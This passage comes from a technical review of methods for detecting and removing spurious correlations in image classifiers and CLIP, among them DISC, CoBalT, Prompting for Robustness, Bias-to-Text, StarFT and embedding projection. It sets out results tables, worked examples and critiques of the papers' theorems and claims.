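Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DISC can't identify the bed as spurious if every cat in the training data lies on one. DISC can also miss a weaker correlation. Suppose a faint watermark appears on 95% of cat images and on no dog images. If the watermark doesn't affect the clustering, about 95% of the cats in every cluster will have it. In the example above, the watermark's score would be 0.24 in both environments, so its variance would be zero and DISC would leave the correlation in place.

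A core concept can also be unstable. Webbed feet help identify a waterbird, but they are hidden when the bird swims. Suppose they are visible in 90% of the waterbird images in one cluster and 20% in the other. The gap is 70 percentage points, the same as for the beds, so webbed feet get the same sensitivity of 0.0077. DISC would then blend images of webbed feet into landbird images and teach the network to ignore a useful feature.

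More data or better clustering can't fully solve this problem. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a binary class $Y$. In the combined data, $X_1$ matches the class in 75% of cases and $X_2$ in 85%. $X_1$ could be the core feature, matching the class in 75% of cases in every environment, while $X_2$ matches it in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in another. Equally, $X_2$ could be the core feature, matching the class in 85% of cases in every environment, while $X_1$ matches it in 80% of cases in one and 70% in the other. Both processes produce the same combined data. Lin and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist in general, so images and class labels alone can't determine which feature is core.

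They also tested this on coloured handwritten digits. EIIL, which infers environments from a biased model, reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was the core feature but 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the class is the same in every environment. With the true environments, it reached 66.4% for shape and 84.7% for colour.

The concept bank gives DISC some of the additional information that Lin and colleagues show is necessary. For example, a person who excludes "beak" from the Waterbirds bank supplies information that DISC could not get from the images and labels alone.

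### The theorem and its conditions

Wu and colleagues also prove that DISC has a lower test error than ERM in a simplified setting. They assume that the network has already learned all the concepts, and they train only a linear classifier with squared loss. The two classes, $y=\pm1$, are equally common. The core features equal $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector. Each spurious concept is either present or absent in a given class and environment, again with noise, and the test images contain no spurious concepts.

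Theorem 1 in the DISC paper states that, under several assumptions, DISC converges exponentially fast and, with probability approaching one, makes fewer test errors than ERM. The theorem assumes that no spurious concept occurs in both classes and that the presence of each one varies enough across environments. It also assumes that the core signal is spread over many features, none of which is strong on its own, that the training set is much larger than the number of core features, and that the number of spurious concepts stays fixed.

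The conditions exclude both the stable watermark and the unstable webbed feet. MetaShift roughly meets these conditions because its training images show cats with beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bikes. Waterbirds does not meet them because both backgrounds occur with both classes.

There is also a gap in the proof. Let $\alpha$ be the share of environments in which beds accompany cats, and $m$ the amount of "bed" that mixing adds to dogs. For simplicity, assume the same values for benches, which accompany dogs. The proof's formulas then give the following weights on "bed":

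$$\hat\gamma_{\text{ERM}}=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha^2},\qquad \hat\gamma_{\text{DISC}}=\frac{\alpha-m}{1+(\alpha-m)^2}.$$

The proof uses the assumption that $\alpha$ is 0 or 1 to conclude that DISC's weights are always smaller in magnitude. But the theorem requires the bed's presence to vary, which puts $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.25$ and $m=0.75$, ERM's weight is 0.24 and DISC's is −0.40. DISC would then use beds as evidence for "dog", rely on them more than ERM does, and make more test errors. In this example, the conclusion holds only if $m$ is less than $2\alpha$, so the theorem needs a limit on how much mixing adds.

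### Results on four datasets

The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. For ISIC it gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.1 / 72.9 | 63.7 / 97.0 | 32.3 / 53.0 | 36.4 |
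| ERM with data augmentation | 65.7 / 75.5 | 76.4 / 87.4 | 35.7 / 55.5 | 38.9 |
| JTT | 64.6 / 74.4 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 33.4 / 52.5 | 33.8 |
| GroupDRO | 66.0 / 73.6 | 90.6 / 91.8 | 30.8 / 52.1 | 36.4 |
| IRM | 64.7 / 73.9 | 75.6 / 87.5 | 30.0 / 50.8 | 45.5 |
| DISC | 73.5 / 75.5 | 88.7 / 93.8 | 36.1 / 53.9 | 55.1 |

DISC's clearest success is on MetaShift, where it beats GroupDRO by 7.5 points on the worst group. All the test images show cats or dogs with shelves, a background that neither class has in training, so worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two class accuracies. With 201 cats and 259 dogs in the test set, the lead amounts to 15 to 20 images. The validation images also show shelves, so any settings chosen on them would already suit the new background.

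On Waterbirds, DISC scores 1.9 points below GroupDRO and also uses group labels. To make the results more stable, Wu and colleagues gave the minority group more weight in training, which requires knowing which images belong to it. They write that training on the other datasets needed no group information. Upweighting the minority group without DISC gave 76.2%, which is 12.5 points above ERM and 12.5 below DISC, so the extra weight may account for half of DISC's gain.

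On the worst group in FMoW, DISC beats ERM with ordinary data augmentation by only 0.4 points, which is too little to mean much because DISC's own score varies by 1.8 points between runs. Wu and colleagues also claim that DISC has the best average accuracy, but their table shows a higher average for ERM with augmentation.

DISC scores 55.1% on ISIC, 9.6 points above the next best method, IRM. It is the only one of the 13 methods to exceed 50%, but its score would still be of little use for diagnosis. The training data strengthen correlations between the diagnosis and seven attributes, including rulers, hair and gel bubbles, and the test data reverse them. A classifier that relies on these attributes will therefore often rank the lesions the wrong way round, which explains why ERM scores below 50%.

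### How much the named concepts matter

To test the parts of DISC, Wu and colleagues replaced its selected concepts with random ones, gave lower weights to images that resemble the sensitive concepts instead of mixing, and computed the sensitivities only once. The table shows worst-group accuracy, or AUROC for ISIC, in per cent. The full method's MetaShift score is 72.6% here instead of 73.5%, and Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

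| | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 64.5 | 85.9 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
| Reweighting instead of mixing | 62.5 | 81.4 | 32.0 | 35.9 |
| Sensitivities computed once | 68.3 | 86.5 | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| Full DISC | 72.6 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 55.1 |

Choosing the right concepts makes a large difference on MetaShift, where random concepts give only 2.4 points more than ERM. On Waterbirds, random concepts come within 2.8 points of the full method. The bank there contains only colours, textures and natural scenes, so a random choice is often a plausible background. On ISIC, random colours and textures account for 12.9 of the 18.7 points that DISC gains over ERM. On Waterbirds and ISIC, a person's choice of categories may contribute as much to the gains as the sensitivity score.

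The highest-scoring concepts look sensible. For cats they were "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain", and for landbirds "bamboo", "forests" and "flowerpot". On ISIC they were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". The bank has no concept for rulers, but Wu and colleagues found that "stripes" resembles the marks on a ruler.

They also tested DISC with the true spurious concepts missing from the concept bank. Without "sofa" and "bed", DISC picked "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley" for cats, and worst-group accuracy dropped by 0.2 points. Without "bamboo" and "forest", it picked "canopy", "ground" and "plant" for landbirds, and accuracy dropped by 0.9 points.

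These results are encouraging, but the bank still contained close substitutes for "bed", such as "bedclothes", "pillow" and "headboard", which describe a bedroom almost as well. The test shows that DISC can work without a particular word. An attribute unlike anything in the bank, such as an artefact of one hospital's scanner, would be harder to handle.

### Discovering concepts without a bank

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) learns concepts from the training images without being given concept names or example images. Its method, CoBalT, trains two copies of a network on different distortions of the same image. An attention mechanism divides each image into a few regions, such as the bird, the trees and the water, and each region is assigned to the nearest entry in a learned dictionary. One copy learns to predict the other's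 assignments, and a contrastive term in the loss keeps the regions' representations distinct. Each dictionary entry then serves as a concept, and one image can contain several concepts.

CoBalT trains a separate classifier on rebalanced data. It picks a concept $k$ at random, then a class, then an image with both. If $n_{k,y}$ is the number of images of class $y$ with concept $k$, the probability of choosing that class is

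$$p_{k,y}=\frac{n_{k,y}^{-\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}n_{k,y'}^{-\lambda}}.$$

Arefin and colleagues describe the aim as balancing the classes within each concept, but at the default $\lambda=1$ the formula overcorrects and favors the rarer class. For a perfect "water" concept on Waterbirds, with 184 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds, it would choose a landbird 85% of the time. Choosing both classes equally often requires $\lambda=0$. The imbalance in the final batches is probably smaller, because most images have several concepts.

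Arefin and colleagues tested CoBalT with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 as the classifier and no group labels at any stage. When they chose the stopping point by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Choosing it by accuracy on the worst combination of class and discovered concept gave 89.0% and 89.2%. Average accuracy probably works well on Waterbirds because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. The CelebA result is more useful to developers with skewed data because it shows that discovered concepts can also help them decide when to stop training.

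CoBalT also handled two spurious attributes at once on UrbanCars, where the background and nearby objects both correlate with the type of car. It reached 80.0%, about three points above the best earlier method. But it depends on concepts that occupy separate regions of the image, and Arefin and colleagues suggest that this limits its benefit on CelebA. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) doesn't require naming attributes. It searches a trained model's latent space for shortcuts the model uses in its predictions, then retrains the model to rely on them less.

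### Concepts found inside CLIP

DISC's discovery step could in principle work on CLIP, since the class embeddings act as the weights of a linear last layer. With a frozen encoder, the CAVs would not need updating. Mixing would take more compute, because each blended image has to pass through the encoder and a developer could no longer compute all the embeddings in advance.

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) extract concepts directly from CLIP's embeddings. They arrange the image embeddings in a matrix $A$ and use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the embeddings vary. These directions often mix unrelated things, such as furniture and animals, so they apply a Varimax rotation, which gives each image large values on a few concepts and near-zero values on the rest. The result is $A\approx ZY^{\top}$, where the columns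 of $Y$ are the concepts and $Z$ records how strongly each image shows them.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on fixed vocabularies. Suppose the embeddings are exactly $A=Z^*C^{*\top}$ for some true concepts $C^*$, and no combination of the fixed concepts $C_W$ comes closer to $C^*$ than a distance $\delta$. Then

$$\min_Z\lVert A-ZC_W^{\top}\rVert_F\;\ge\;\sigma_k(Z^*)\,\delta,$$

where $\sigma_k(Z^*)$ is the smallest singular value of $Z^*$. The error can't be removed by choosing better coefficients. DISC doesn't reconstruct embeddings, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly, but its bank has the same weakness. If no concept in the bank resembles the spurious attribute, DISC has no direction to score.

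Learning the concepts from data doesn't reveal which of them are spurious. On Waterbirds, Zhao and colleagues match each concept to descriptions that combine a bird with a background, and flag concepts whose best matches share a background but name different birds, so someone must already suspect the background. Leaving the flagged concepts out of the embeddings raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy for CLIP's ViT-B/32 from 38.1% to 60.7%. On CelebA, where they treated eyeglasses instead of gender as the spurious attribute, worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%.

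Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which express an embedding as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies one to CLIP's ResNet-50 and trains a linear classifier on the resulting concepts, keeping the five largest weights for each class. It tests the classifier on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on the matching background. DISC could not identify the background as spurious in this version, because the correlation has no exceptions. *Discover-then-Name* instead has a person sort the ten selected concepts into those that describe birds and those that don't. The classifier's overall accuracy was 82.8% before any correction.

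*From What to How* also left the final judgement to people. It automatically flagged components of CLIP that contributed more than expected to confident ImageNet predictions. People then inspected these components and found over 220 failure cases, including spurious correlations. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) and *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) instead use a language model to flag background concepts.

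Concepts can also constrain how CLIP changes during fine-tuning. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning preserved only 19% of the features an autoencoder had identified in the original model. Their method penalises features that are active for an image during fine-tuning but were inactive in pretrained CLIP. This should stop fine-tuning from adding new spurious features, but it doesn't penalise features that were already active, such as the water behind a waterbird. They report matching or exceeding the best earlier methods on variants of ImageNet, but these results don't measure worst-group accuracy.

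## Finding spurious attributes through language and retraining against them

CLIP can represent a concept from a description alone, without the example images that DISC's concept bank needs. For example, the embedding of "a bird in front of water" can be used to sort training images by background. This replaces labelling by hand if someone already suspects the background. Otherwise, the developer first has to find the right words, perhaps in captions of the images that a classifier gets wrong.

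### CLIP often recognises the attribute better than the class

In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used CLIP's large vision transformer to predict both the class and the spurious attribute zero-shot. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 59.4% for the type of bird (the class) and 90.6% for the background (the spurious attribute). On CelebA, it was 77.7% for hair colour and 95.0% for gender. Larger encoders narrowed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy for the attribute, but not for the class.

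*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* reports similar measurements. The table shows zero-shot worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, class | 43.2 | 82.9 | 90.8 |
| ViT-L/14, attribute | 72.0 | 97.1 | 85.3 |
| ResNet-50, class | 40.0 | 62.7 | 84.6 |
| ResNet-50, attribute | 68.1 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

The attribute isn't always easier to predict. On MetaShift, CLIP distinguishes cats from dogs about as well as it distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes, or better. The two papers' figures for how well a large CLIP model recognises the Waterbirds backgrounds differ by almost 19 points. The papers used different prompts ("Bird in front of a forest" in one, "a photo of a bird in a forest" in the other) and perhaps different versions of the encoder.

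The training images already have class labels, so CLIP only has to predict the attribute, not recognise the bird, to assign each image to a group. If the ResNet-50 encoder is as accurate on the training images as in the table, it finds at least 38 of the 56 waterbirds on land, compared with 26 for zero-shot errors and 45 for PPA. False flags also matter because waterbirds on water greatly outnumber those on land.

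Setlur and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the difference. In their model, the class $y=\pm1$ and the attribute $c=\pm1$ agree with probability $p>0.5$. An image contains a core feature, which equals $y$ plus noise, and the attribute $c$ without noise. Each caption states either the class or the attribute, and all four possible captions are equally common. For embeddings with only two dimensions, the text encoder that minimises their contrastive loss gives

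$$t(y=a) = t(c=a) = (1, a), \qquad a=\pm1.$$

"Waterbird" and "water" then have the same embedding, so the zero-shot classifiers for the class and the attribute always make the same prediction. In a minority group, where $y=-c$, every correct prediction of the attribute is a wrong prediction of the class, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. If the core feature is noisy enough, the shared classifier mostly predicts the attribute, and its accuracy on the class in that group falls below 50%.

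CLIP is less extreme than this. In the Waterbirds measurements by Setlur and colleagues, the two worst-group accuracies add up to 150%, so the text encoder must distinguish the bird from the background to some extent. The theoretical result also depends on the embedding being small. In the solution they derive for more dimensions, the third dimension already separates the class from the attribute.

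### Prompting for Robustness

Setlur and colleagues use these predictions in Prompting for Robustness (PfR), which needs class labels and a description of the attribute:

1. Write a text for each value of the attribute. For Waterbirds, these are "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest".
2. Give every training image the attribute value $\hat c$ whose text embedding is most similar to the image's.
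3. Combine this value with the class label to form the pseudo-group $\hat g=(y,\hat c)$.
4. Train a linear classifier $f$ on the frozen image embeddings with GroupDRO, using the pseudo-groups in place of true ones:

$$\min_f\;\max_{\hat g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid \hat g\big].$$

The table compares PfR with methods that train the same kind of linear classifier. It gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. In MNLI, a text dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "no" and "never". For the two text datasets, a Llama-2 language model predicts the spurious attribute.

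| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.7 / 98.8 | 54.8 / 95.0 | 61.4 / 92.4 | 67.3 / 87.7 |
| JTT | 85.9 / 95.5 | 82.5 / 92.7 | 72.7 / 90.5 | 72.8 / 86.7 |
| PfR | 91.1 / 94.3 | 88.1 / 92.0 | 77.8 / 88.7 | 81.3 / 84.6 |
| GroupDRO, true groups | 93.2 / 94.4 | 90.8 / 92.3 | 80.2 / 86.5 | 81.5 / 84.4 |

PfR comes within three points of GroupDRO on all four datasets, so CLIP's attribute labels replace human ones with little loss. Including the background in the class prompts did not help. Zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.4% with it and 59.4% without it.

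PfR uses knowledge of the spurious attribute but doesn't consistently outperform methods that infer the groups. With ViT-L/14, PPA scored lower than PfR on Waterbirds but higher on CelebA.

Setlur and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 bounds PfR's worst-group error by the sum of a sampling term, which shrinks as the training set grows, and the average error of the predicted attributes. The proof replaces the error within each group with the average error, which isn't valid for small groups. CLIP could mislabel the background of 48 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and its average error on the Waterbirds training set would still be only 1%. PfR would then treat most of the group as waterbirds on water.

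### Pseudo-labels for prompt tuning

Debiased Prompt Tuning (DPT) starts with the same zero-shot attribute labels but trains a prompt instead of a linear classifier. The prompt consists of 6 or 12 trainable vectors followed by the class name, and both encoders stay frozen. If $N_g$ is the size of pseudo-group $g$ and $\bar p_g$ is the mean probability that the model assigns to the correct class in that group, each image in the group gets the weight

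$$w_g\propto\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big].$$

DPT then rescales the weights so that every class has the same total. With $\eta=0$, the groups within a class share its weight equally. A larger $\eta$ gives more weight to groups that the model classifies badly. For example, with $\eta=2$ and two groups whose mean probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the harder group gets 69% of its class's weight. DPT re-estimates the weights in every batch and moves the old values 30% of the way towards the new ones.

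With ViT-L/14, DPT raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary prompt tuning by 28.1 points on Waterbirds, 64.5 on CelebA and 3.0 on MetaShift. On all three datasets, it scored within about one point of prompt tuning with GroupDRO and true group labels. This is surprising on Waterbirds, where the attribute labels were only 72.0% accurate in the worst group. Imperfect pseudo-groups can therefore be good enough, as Sagawa and colleagues also found when they replaced gender with lipstick in GroupDRO.

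DPT needs no group annotations, but someone has to know that the background or gender is the problem to write the attribute prompts.

### Losses that include the attribute

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* puts the attribute directly into a contrastive loss and trains only CLIP's projection layers. All its additional losses have the same form. For an anchor $i$ with positives $P$ and negatives $Q$, the loss is the mean over $p\in P$ of

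$$-\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot b_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p'\in P}e^{a_i\cdot b_{p'}/\tau}+\sum_{q\in Q}e^{a_i\cdot b_q/\tau}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are either both image embeddings or both text embeddings. Two of the losses define positives by class, one for images and one for text. The other two define them by the spurious attribute. The attribute loss for text needs only descriptions, while the one for images needs an attribute label for every image. The method adds both class losses and one of the attribute losses to CLIP's original loss.

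The attribute loss for images treats waterbirds on land as negatives for waterbirds on water, whereas contrastive adapters pull these two groups together. Separating the groups could help the model represent the background and the bird as distinct features, but it doesn't remove the background from the embedding.

The paper's abstract reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds that is 23 points higher than ERM with ResNet-50 and 32 points higher with ViT-L/14. Almost all of this gain comes from CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss. Fine-tuning with that loss alone gave 77.1% and 89.7%, while the best versions with the additional losses gave 77.5% and 90.5%.

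The additional losses had a clearer effect on which parts of the image the model used. The paper measures this with a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between GradCAM heat maps and a box around the bird, adjusted for the maps of other classes. With ResNet-50, the score for the worst group was 0.128 after ordinary contrastive fine-tuning and 0.587 with the attribute loss for images. Pretrained CLIP already scored 0.479, so most of the improvement restores what ordinary fine-tuning had lost. With the vision transformer, the difference was negligible.

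It's also possible to train against a named attribute without any class labels. Pang, Hoang and Zhou (2024), in *Cross-Modality Debiasing*, train an adapter $A$ that makes an image equally similar to opposing descriptions, such as "a photo of a male people" and "a photo of a female people" (their wording). If $u$ is the original embedding and $q$ contains the softmax probabilities of the descriptions for $A(u)$, their loss is

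$$L = 1-H(q)-\eta\cos\big(u,A(u)\big),\qquad H(q)=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i.$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is highest when all the descriptions are equally likely. The cosine term keeps the new embedding close to the old one. The method, L-DRO, doesn't need group labels for the training images, but Pang and colleagues use group labels in the validation set to choose the model.

With the ViT-B/32 encoder, L-DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 70.6% to 79.2%. The gain depended heavily on how the opposing descriptions were worded. When they used "male" and "not male" instead of "female" and "male", accuracy dropped to 37.8%, far below that of the zero-shot classifier. CLIP may represent negation poorly, so the two descriptions may not have been real opposites.

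### Finding the name in captions

The methods above assume that someone has identified the attribute. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, instead look for it in descriptions of a classifier's mistakes. Their method, Bias-to-Text, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier by ERM and run it on the validation images. For each class, separate the misclassified images $D_{\text{wrong}}$ from the correctly classified ones $D_{\text{correct}}$.
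2. Use an image-captioning model to describe the misclassified images, and extract common keywords from the captions.
3. Score each keyword $k$ by how much more similar it is to the misclassified images than to the others:

$$s(k)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{wrong}}}u_x\cdot v_k\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{correct}}}u_x\cdot v_k,$$

where $u_x$ and $v_k$ are CLIP's embeddings of the image and the keyword.

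4. Keep keywords with a score above 1.0, and insert them into prompts such as "a photo of a bird in the [keyword]".
5. Use these prompts to assign training images to pseudo-groups, and train a new classifier with GroupDRO.

The third step removes words that describe the whole class. Captions of misclassified waterbirds often contain "bird", but so would captions of the correctly classified ones. The table shows some of the published scores, which are probably multiplied by 100, since cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2.

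| Class | Keywords and scores |
|---|---|
| Waterbird | bamboo forest 3.61, bamboo 2.85, forest 2.27, bird −0.09, pond −0.27 |
| Landbird | seagull 3.10, beach 2.45, water 1.51, lake 1.25 |
| Blond | man 1.06, player 0.35, face −0.28, actress −1.63 |

The keywords describe the minority groups. For example, "man" is a keyword for the blond class because the classifier often fails to label blond men as blond. Its score is only just above the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold would have missed the best-known spurious attribute in CelebA. Scores also differ in scale between models. Three alternatives to CLIP gave "man" scores from 1.19 to 4.04.

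The highest-scoring keyword for landbirds, "seagull", names a bird rather than a background. The captioning model apparently mistook landbirds over water for seagulls, which suggests that it relies on the same spurious correlation as the classifier. The keyword is still helpful because it points to the sea, but a person has to interpret it.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent.

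| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 |
| JTT | 83.8 / 89.3 | 81.5 / 88.1 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 |
| GroupDRO, Bias-to-Text groups | 90.7 / 92.1 | 90.4 / 93.2 |
| GroupDRO, true groups | 89.9 / 91.5 | 90.0 / 93.3 |

The groups from Bias-to-Text work as well as the true groups. Kim and colleagues suggest that the true labels contain errors, but the differences are also small enough to be due to chance. The ERM and Correct-N-Contrast figures come from fully retrained ResNet-50s, so the comparison doesn't show how well the discovered groups would correct a classifier built on CLIP. CelebA is a harder test than Waterbirds, whose balanced validation set makes discovery easier than usual by providing many misclassified images to caption.

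Kim and colleagues applied the method to CLIP's zero-shot predictions on ImageNet. For ants that CLIP had classified as bees, one keyword was "flower", a plausible spurious attribute. For the class "fly", the keyword "bee" revealed mislabeled images of bees.

Other keywords are harder to classify. An ImageNet classifier failed on squat toilets in photographs of household objects from countries with different incomes, so "hole" became a keyword for toilet seats. The hole is part of the object, and the problem is a narrow training set.

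*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* also includes a discovery step, but it starts from a fixed list of object names. An object detector searches the training images for each object, and the method ranks the objects by

$$\delta(s)=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{images with } s)-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{images without } s).$$

For CLIP's ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy on can openers was 45.2 points higher when a can was visible, and accuracy on erasers was 18.5 points higher when a hand was visible. A large difference doesn't prove that the attribute is spurious. For example, taxis are easier to recognise when they are yellow, but their colour is a legitimate clue. In the paper's method, a person therefore makes the final decision about whether an attribute is spurious.

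Retraining on a discovered attribute is hard to evaluate when the test set is small. The paper fine-tuned CLIP to distinguish baby pacifiers from water bottles and tested it on 50 images per class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 30.8% to 96.2%, but ERM also reached 96.2%.

### Spurious descriptions from a language model

In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues prompt a language model for common spurious correlations in image classification instead of searching for mistakes. The language model returns general categories such as background, texture and resolution, and further prompts produce specific phrases such as "in the mountains" or "on the beach". No one has to examine the dataset, but the phrases may be unrelated to its actual spurious attributes.

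StarFT fine-tunes CLIP with the usual contrastive loss and adds a penalty. For each batch, it creates a second set of captions $S_j$ by adding random spurious phrases to the class descriptions. It then compares how the fine-tuned model and the original CLIP distribute probability over these captions. With $x_i$ and $s_j$ for the fine-tuned model's image and caption embeddings, the probabilities are

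$$q_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{j'}e^{x_i\cdot s_{j'}/\tau}},$$

where $j$ and $j'$ run only over captions of other classes. If $\tilde q_i$ is the corresponding distribution for the original CLIP, the full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{contrastive}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde q_i\,\|\,q_i).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the penalty discourages fine-tuning from strengthening the connection between images and spurious phrases. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and decreases during training.

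After fine-tuning on ImageNet, StarFT reached a worst-group accuracy of 40.2% on Waterbirds, 14.3 points above the original CLIP. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy to 21.5%. StarFT is a better starting point than the original CLIP, but it still does worse than guessing on the worst group. Neither fine-tuned model was trained on Waterbirds, so these figures aren't comparable with those of PfR or Bias-to-Text.

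The penalty can't easily explain an improvement over the original CLIP, because it only keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original. ImageNet contains many bird species, so fine-tuning may have made the model better at recognizing birds while the penalty kept the influence of backgrounds roughly constant.

An experiment on four variants of ImageNet also casts doubt on the importance of the spurious phrases. Average accuracy was 60.6% without the penalty, 63.2% with the penalty on plain class descriptions, 63.8% with random text added and 64.2% with spurious phrases. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the retrained model close to the original. Kim, Jeong and colleagues don't report the same comparison for Waterbirds.

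### Attributes that are hard to put into words

Backgrounds and gender are easy tests for language-based methods because internet captions often mention them. The theory of Setlur and colleagues assumes that half of all captions state the attribute. An image encoder can also learn a feature that captions never mention, but then the text encoder has no examples that connect the feature to words. If one hospital's scanner leaves a faint pattern on its X-rays, CLIP's image embeddings might contain the pattern even though no prompt can pick it out. Bias-to-Text would have this problem twice, because both the captioning model and the CLIP score depend on words.

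An approximate name may not be enough either. Pang and colleagues tried to reduce CLIP's reliance on age when classifying hair colour in CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.5% to 84.3% with prompts based on "old" and "young", but rose only to 79.1% with "adult" and "juvenile", and fell to 71.2% with "mature" and "immature". These words are close in meaning, so an attribute with no common name could be much harder to correct.

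Setlur and colleagues ran the only medical test among these studies. The task was to detect pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on X-rays. A classifier may learn to detect the tube and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes both images and text, labeled 2,400 X-rays for the presence of a drain. The prompt had to explain where doctors insert the drain and which way it points. With features from MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, ERM reached 51.8% accuracy on the worst group, contrastive adapters 60.2% and PfR 68.6%. Average accuracy was between 76% and 78% for all three.

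This is promising, but the same GPT-4V labels defined the groups for both training and evaluation, and there were no public human labels to check them against. Setlur and colleagues take ERM's large gap as evidence that GPT-4V detected the drains. But even random drain labels could produce a gap if one class were harder than the other. Researchers also already knew about the drains, so the experiment tests whether a model can label a rare attribute from a detailed description, not whether it can discover one.

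Kim and colleagues acknowledge that captioning models may describe medical and satellite images poorly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* recommends using the image-based attribute loss with labelled images when CLIP doesn't connect an attribute to its name. SpurCon is a compromise that needs only a few labelled examples. *RaVL* (2024) looks for misleading image regions in a fine-tuned model and trains against them, so it can start from the image instead of a word.

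## Removing spurious directions from embeddings without training

Text that names a spurious attribute gives a direction in CLIP's embedding space. A user can remove that direction from the embeddings that zero-shot classification compares, instead of retraining a classifier to ignore the attribute. This leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, and most such methods need no labelled images.

### Orthogonal projection

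Let the columns of a matrix $A$ be the embeddings of texts that describe the attribute. Any embedding $x$ is the sum of a combination of these columns, $Ab$, and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. Perpendicular means that $A^{\top}(x-Ab)=0$, so $b=(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}x$, and the remainder is

$$x-Ab=P_0x,\qquad P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}.$$

For a single direction $v$ of length one, this simplifies to $P_0x=x-(v\cdot x)\,v$. PPA applies the same formula to class names to make a classifier more biased.

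Suppose embeddings have only two axes, one for the bird and one for the background. The text "waterbird" is at (0.6, 0.8), "landbird" is at (−0.6, −0.8), and an image of a waterbird on land is at (0.6, −0.8). The image scores 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 for "waterbird" and 0.28 for "landbird", so CLIP misclassifies it. Removing the background axis leaves the image at (0.6, 0). The scores become 0.36 and −0.36, so the prediction is correct.

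Projecting the image embedding, the class text embeddings or both gives the same scores, because $P_0$ is symmetric and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The choice can change the prediction only if the user then rescales the class embeddings to length one and projection has shortened them by different amounts.

The result depends on removing the right direction. If the removed direction is tilted by an angle $\theta$ from the background axis towards the bird axis, so that $v=(\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$, the waterbird on land scores $0.36-\sin^2\theta$ for "waterbird", and a waterbird on water, at (0.6, 0.8), scores $(0.6\cos\theta-0.8\sin\theta)^2$.

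| Tilt | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 15° | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 30° | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 45° | −0.14 | 0.02 |

Both margins shrink because the projection now also removes part of the bird feature. At 36.9°, $v$ is the "waterbird" text itself, and every image scores zero for both classes. A text about water could tilt this way, since captions of water scenes often mention waterbirds. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and may spread the bird feature over many of them, so one tilted direction should do less damage than in this example.

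### Directions from a supplied name

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) requires the user to name the spurious attribute. The columns of $A$ are embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a female", and the method projects only the class embeddings.

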